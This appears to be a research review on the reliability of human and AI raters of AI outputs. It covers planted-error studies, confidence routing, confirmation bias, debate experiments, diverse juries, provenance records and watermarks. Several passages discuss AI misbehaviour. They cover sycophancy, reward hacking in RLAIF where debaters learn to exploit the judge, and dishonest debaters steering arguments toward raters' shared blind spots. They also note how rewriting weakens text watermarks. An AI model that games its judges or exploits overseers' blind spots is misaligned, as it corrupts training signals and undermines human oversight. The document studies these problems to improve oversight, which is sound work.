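The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. That corresponds to a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, which indicates a strong tendency to accept the AI's scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still caught only 55% of the scores that were off by four points.

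If 5% of the AI's scores were wrong and the experts performed the same way, about 19% of their objections would be justified. Errors might be harder to catch in ordinary use, because the researchers had told the experts that the AI could be wrong and had excluded errors that required knowledge from outside the video to detect.

The experts revised 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. Dong and colleagues take these low rates to mean that noticing an error doesn't lead people to act on it. But someone who rejects a bad AI score should usually keep their own, so a low revision rate is a problem only where the expert's first rating was wrong.

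However, the AI caught one error that all 12 experts missed. A video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, when it happens earlier, in interphase. The experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Adding more teachers without a background in biology probably wouldn't have helped.

The comparison depends on what counts as a correct score. A single researcher decided this after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, and this may have favoured the AI. The catch rates for the planted errors barely depended on how the researchers defined the correct score.

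### How far the errors resemble those with media

Judging whether an answer is correct is similar to judging whether a photograph is real, but the evidence for this similarity is much stronger for some error patterns than for others.

| Pattern in media judgment | Evidence when people rate AI outputs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on surface cues | Raters approved well-formed wrong answers and code that passed simple tests | Measured, in small studies |
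| Shared errors | Raters agreed with one another more than with the truth, and all 12 teachers missed one error | Measured, in a few tasks |
| Drifting suspicion | One small study whose tasks and forms changed along the way | Mostly inferred |
| Conforming because agreement earns a better score | The incentive can exist, but its effect on AI raters is unmeasured | Inferred |

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators and two analysts, all academics, judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to treat fluent wording, a clear structure and plausible citations as signs that an answer was right. They also conflated qualities they were supposed to rate separately, such as correctness and relevance. In one answer, Gemini described a Brussels summit that had never taken place and cited respectable sources about related topics. A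 reader who only checked that the sources were real could have believed the answer. The study's evidence is mostly descriptive, and a sample of five people is too small to show how common these habits are.

Cues can also become less reliable over time, as they do with AI images. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues often began by looking for familiar errors, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these errors, so their absence was no longer strong evidence that a program was correct.

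The same study contains good evidence of shared errors, although it doesn't present it that way. Programmers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were all the verdicts had in common, two programmers' verdicts should have had a correlation of about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49) with each other. The actual correlation was 0.63, so the programmers were evidently also responding to something else, probably whether the program passed the simple tests that most of them thought of writing. A majority vote would have repeated the resulting errors.

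Raters could become more or less suspicious over time. Members of r/RealOrAI became more inclined to call things AI over a year, while Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators accepted more wrong answers as the tasks became denser. But the questions and rating forms in their study changed from round to round, so it can't separate a change in the evaluators from a change in the work.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material might cause paid raters' preferences to drift toward responses that give immediate comfort. Testing this hypothesis properly would require records that AI companies hold. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from people who moderate harmful content, but a rater for Google's AI products described similar conditions to The Guardian. As quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*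 (2025), she linked the pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, to anxiety and panic attacks, though nobody has shown how this affected her ratings.

Scoring raters by how often they agree with one another could make shared errors worse, and critics of Community Notes make a similar argument about its contributors. If a company checked quality this way, a teacher who had caught the mistake about DNA would have disagreed with all the others and looked careless. Wen and colleagues avoided this by paying for correct answers, but that requires questions whose answers are already known. Some developers may not check agreement at all. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers left agreement statistics out of their methods sections.

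### Where the comparison breaks down

People should be better at judging AI outputs than at judging faces, because they can often check an AI answer without relying on how it looks. The raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) searched the web to verify individual sentences, and programmers can run code. Someone looking at a photograph can sometimes trace its source, but has no test comparable to running code.

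How accurately people judge AI output depends on how much time they have and which checks they choose. Programmers who ran two or three simple tests were still misled. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A thorough check, where one exists, can therefore fix much of the problem.

Some errors are hard to check because people disagree about what counts as one. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in text that AI systems had written from data. They largely agreed on which systems made more factual errors (an alpha of 0.81), but hardly at all on which text was misleading. An accurate sentence can still leave a false impression, and a web search won't show whether it does.

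Many ratings of AI outputs have no correct answer to check against, unlike judgments of whether a photograph is AI-generated. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce how nine experts scored business proposals. For seven of them, one method worked less well when it included the expert's own description of their criteria. The experts may not have known exactly how they judged, or they may have described their standards differently when asked later. The method might also have handled long descriptions poorly.

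When a rating depends on the rater's values, disagreement among raters is part of the result. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, a study of how many raters benchmarks need, uses 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. A panel this large can show that a response seems safe to most people but dangerous to a minority, which an average of three ratings can't show. When people judge whether media is real or synthetic, there is a single right answer, and a larger crowd is useful mainly for getting closer to it.

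*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports Google's statement to Engadget that raters assess style and format as well as content. Google said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. A rater with no knowledge of medicine can reasonably judge whether a medical answer is well laid out, but someone may later read the combined score as a measure of accuracy.

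The largest difference between judging fake images and rating AI outputs is that training adapts the AI system to its raters. People who make fake images also adapt, by discarding attempts that look wrong, but they rarely have a record of what thousands of viewers believed. RLHF uses a record of raters' judgments as training data. Training therefore does little to discourage errors that raters overlook, and it rewards errors that they find convincing.

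RLHF doesn't have to make a system more sycophantic. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's Llama model with the same base but different later training, and finds that sycophancy fell roughly tenfold in the newer one. Training aimed specifically at sycophancy cut it from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. Researchers have identified sycophancy and can test for it with questions whose answers they know, but developers can't aim training at an error that all their raters share and nobody has noticed.

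## Methods for getting more reliable judgments, and how they tested

Raters can be wrong because they have too little evidence, trust an AI system too much, or all tend to make the same mistake. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, showing raters an AI system's verdict gives them more evidence but may also lead them all to repeat its errors.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

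In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested several remedies on the same task, judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Raters recruited online could search the web to check the sentences. An AI rater did the same job by splitting each sentence into claims, searching for evidence, picking out quotations and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

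They then combined the AI's verdicts with those of the human raters. When the AI's confidence was above 62%, they used its verdict. Otherwise, they used the raters' majority verdict. In the final version, the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict.

| Who decided | Sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
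| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, or people where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Only the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about went to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The published figures imply that on the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%. The AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the sentences it was unsure about than on the rest, while people's was only 11 points lower. Routing helped only because people found these sentences less hard than the AI did.

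Routing by confidence can't catch confident mistakes. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 125 of these were above the threshold, so nobody checked them. They make up roughly three quarters of the errors that remained in the best version. Under this rule, the deepfake detector would have kept a fake Kim Jong-un video from human reviewers, because it gave the video only a 2% chance of being fake. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably makes the measured accuracy slightly too high.

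Routing may also help people stay attentive when their job is to check an AI's verdicts. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that auditors find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. About 40% of the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences were wrong, compared with 12% overall.

### Evidence without a verdict

To find out what kind of help raters needed, the DeepMind researchers divided them into ten groups. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, did reliably better, at 73.3%.

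This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where it was right (84 to 86%), but worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences, the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

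The over-reliance was clear only when the verdict came with reasons or a confidence score. A verdict alone had no reliable effect. Raters who read a well-argued verdict may judge only whether the argument sounds right, while raters who see only quotations still have to work out what they imply. The quotations can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

The evidence probably contributed less than the full rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. To get enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers reopened the evidence version to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so some raters had more practice. In a later round, practised raters working without help individually got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Routing uncertain sentences to them gave 90.3% accuracy. Practice could therefore account for about half of the two-point gain.

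By that later round, the evidence no longer helped reliably, and showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were still right only about 60% of the time, so following them reduced raters' accuracy more as the raters improved. Raters may need different help, or none, as they gain experience.

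### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Asking people to check an AI's answer doesn't always make them trust it less when it is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants estimated which answer was right, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up.

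Participants' final answers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done just as well by accepting all its answers and skipping the research. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, although their confidence rose less for those. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 20% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence only from 75%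 to 79%. Their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because it drops to zero for the 20% that the search exposes.

The actual rise therefore suggests, as Recchia and colleagues conclude, that people gave too much weight to whatever seemed to support the AI. But GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, so misleading search results for a few of them could have shifted the average considerably.

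Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model outscored both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered from their own knowledge if they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That would raise their scores with the model without anyone evaluating its arguments, and the benefit would disappear once the model could correctly answer every question its users could. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the message counts alone don't establish this explanation.

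One way to discourage people from accepting an answer without question is to show them arguments for and against several possible answers. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts and chose the law each one broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose the right one more often than people who saw a single suggestion with reasons. People decided faster with a single suggestion when it was right. The AI was wrong about one of the two illegal posts each person saw, an error rate far too high for a working tool, so the experiment can't establish which design would be better overall.

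*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision: limited expertise, biased judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Debate is meant to address limited expertise. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it, so the judge only needs to follow the dispute.

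### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological subject, such as quantum computers or supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, with three short turns per side. The researchers recruited non-experts and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief about the subject.

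In the main test, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The gain is less certain than it appears. Of the 92 people, 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. Their starting accuracy was below both the 50% expected from guessing and the average of about 48% for all participants, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. Their final accuracy was not reliably above 50%, or above that of the people who heard a single adviser. Including another 127 people, who read a debate before discussing it in groups, gives stronger evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read the debate and before the discussion. Across both sets of people, accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%.

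The largest gains came from combining people's verdicts. Carro and colleagues used the individual answers from these two experiments to calculate how small groups would have voted. A simple vote was correct 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. A vote that gave more weight to more confident people was correct 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterwards.

Most of these gains came from the debates rather than from voting. Before the debates, individuals were right slightly less than half the time, and voting lowered the score, as it does whenever most judges are wrong. Afterwards, individuals were right more than half the time, and a simple vote scored only about two points higher than they did. Weighting votes by confidence added the equivalent of two more correct verdicts out of 72.

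Weighting judgments by confidence can help only if confident people are more accurate. Here, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. The same method could reduce accuracy on AI-generated faces, where confidence was often a poor guide to who was right. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People were right 63.0% of the time before talking in groups of two to four and 62.2% afterward.

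### Debate with weaker AI judges

Developers may want to use AI judges because people can't rate enough outputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model solved programming or logic problems and the weaker one judged whether its answers were correct. In the baseline, the solver defended its answer. In debate, another copy of the stronger model could agree with the answer or criticise it. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could check every verdict.

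Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, raising the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers by 7 to 16 points. It had no detectable effect in the other two. Where debate helped, the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before, but the share of wrong answers it approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which is especially valuable in training.

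Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of summarising it. In one of the pairings that didn't benefit, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge apparently relied on the critic's opinion instead of checking. Both conditions failed in both pairings that didn't benefit, so five pairings are too few to show how much each condition matters.

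Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer who wanted only a better verdict could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the longer exchange.

Results also differed between AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many AI judges could already identify the correct statement, so reading a debate could help them little and might lead them to change a correct answer.

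Training debaters on a judge's verdicts is a harder test, because they can learn what persuades that judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind report, describes such a test on mathematics problems. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge instead of human raters, and reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task properly. Models trained directly on the judge's scores learned to hack them, and debate training reduced this hacking. It may not eliminate it, since Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debate training made answers more accurate but debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

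### Why systematic errors threaten debate

A debate about a long proof or a large program can involve far more steps than any person could check. In the theory of debate, the debaters break the problem into smaller and smaller questions, so the judge needs to rule only on the disputed ones. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, describe the aim as guaranteeing correct human judgments on problems that are as complex as possible.

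Such a guarantee can survive random mistakes, because asking several people removes most of them. But if everyone misjudges the same question, a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards it and win. Irving notes that a systematic bias could make the outcome unsafe even if people could examine every branch of the argument, so faster checking would not solve the problem.

Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018 and later became AISI's chief scientist, suggests a partial solution in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and another, Bob, argues against it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions that together make up at most ε of the distribution. If Alice still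 wins against the best possible opponent, her argument doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments that might be wrong.

It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how reliable people's judgments are. Suppose people misjudge 1% of 100,000 everyday questions. A debater who needs only 50 questions could choose them all from the 1,000 that people misjudge, so people could be 99% reliable in general and still be wrong every time in that debate. Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask would avoid this problem, but people might misjudge a much larger share of those.

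The rule can also reject true claims. A commenter on Irving's post noted that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions relevant to the claim, which may make up only a tiny part of the distribution. Alice would then have almost no usable human judgments to support her. It is also unclear how to estimate ε for questions whose answers nobody can check. One reply proposes giving expert teams more time on a sample, but that helps only if the extra effort removes the errors.

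### Juries with different blind spots

In another 2026 paper, which Carro and colleagues summarise, Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries as a defence against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors. In an invented example, a trick fools each juror on 10% of questions. If all the jurors have the same blind spots, the trick fools a majority on 10% of questions, however large the jury is. If their blind spots are independent, it fools a majority of a three-person jury on 2.8% of questions and a majority of a seven-person jury on about 0.3%. A skilled debater could still search for those questions, but there would be far fewer of them.

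Carro and colleagues tested part of this idea with panels of AI judges. They instructed some judges on each panel to start with a true general belief and others with a false one, had them read a debate, and then let them discuss it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those in a wrong minority switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time, even though the judges in the correct minority had been more confident on average.

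The pattern reversed in panels of different models. With seven judges, 11.1% of judges in a correct minority gave in to the majority, compared with 27.8% of those in a wrong minority, and discussion raised the panel's accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The reversal was less certain with three judges. The judges in these mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from that of the personalities. It also can't show that people would behave the same way. Discussion barely changed average accuracy among Carro and colleagues' human participants.

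The debaters in these experiments argued for statements the researchers had assigned to them, and they couldn't search for the jury's weakest point. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary debates than about the deliberate exploitation that concerns Voudouris, Witte and Akata.

Diversity may be harder to achieve when AI systems supply most of the arguments. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training AI agents that do safety research will concentrate their remaining mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. A companion post adds that existing forms of debate have no good way to combine such correlated evidence.

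### Records and watermarks for media

If a synthetic portrait looks exactly like a photograph, even skilled judges can't tell which it is by debating its skin or lighting. Provenance records and watermarks give people something to check besides appearance.

A provenance record is a signed history of a file. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, a camera or editing program calculates a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so an edited file no longer matches its record unless the editing program adds a new signed entry.

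A valid record shows which device or program signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. It also doesn't prove that a caption is true, although a trustworthy date could expose old footage presented as new. Misleading captions matter here because most of the posts in the large study of Community Notes on visual media paired genuine material with a misleading description.

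Camera records are often missing. Many devices don't create them, many apps discard them when they compress a picture, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's history. Suppose that 5% of the images in a feed are synthetic, that 10% of the real photographs still have a valid camera record, and that no synthetic image has one. About 5.5% of the images without a record are then synthetic, so a missing record is almost no evidence that an image is synthetic. If 90% of the real photographs kept their records, the share would be about 34%. A missing record would then be a good reason to investigate, but most images without one would still be real.

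A watermark is a pattern that the generator hides in the content itself. It can therefore survive some changes, such as moderate compression, that remove a separate record. In text, a generator can use a secret key to divide the possible words in half at each step and then slightly favour one half. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that average, so someone with the key can be confident that the text is watermarked.

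Rewriting weakens this evidence. If someone replaces half the words without regard to the pattern, the expected count of favoured words falls to 115, only about two standard deviations above average. Short texts also give weak evidence, because 13 favoured words out of 20 could easily be chance. Heavy editing can damage watermarks in images too.

Watermarks work only for generators that add them. People can choose a system without one, or run an open model themselves and turn the watermark off, so the absence of a watermark doesn't show that an image is real. A visible watermark doesn't help if nobody pays attention to it. For example, a sheriff's office in Utah shared a generated picture of the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting even though the picture still had the Grok watermark on it.
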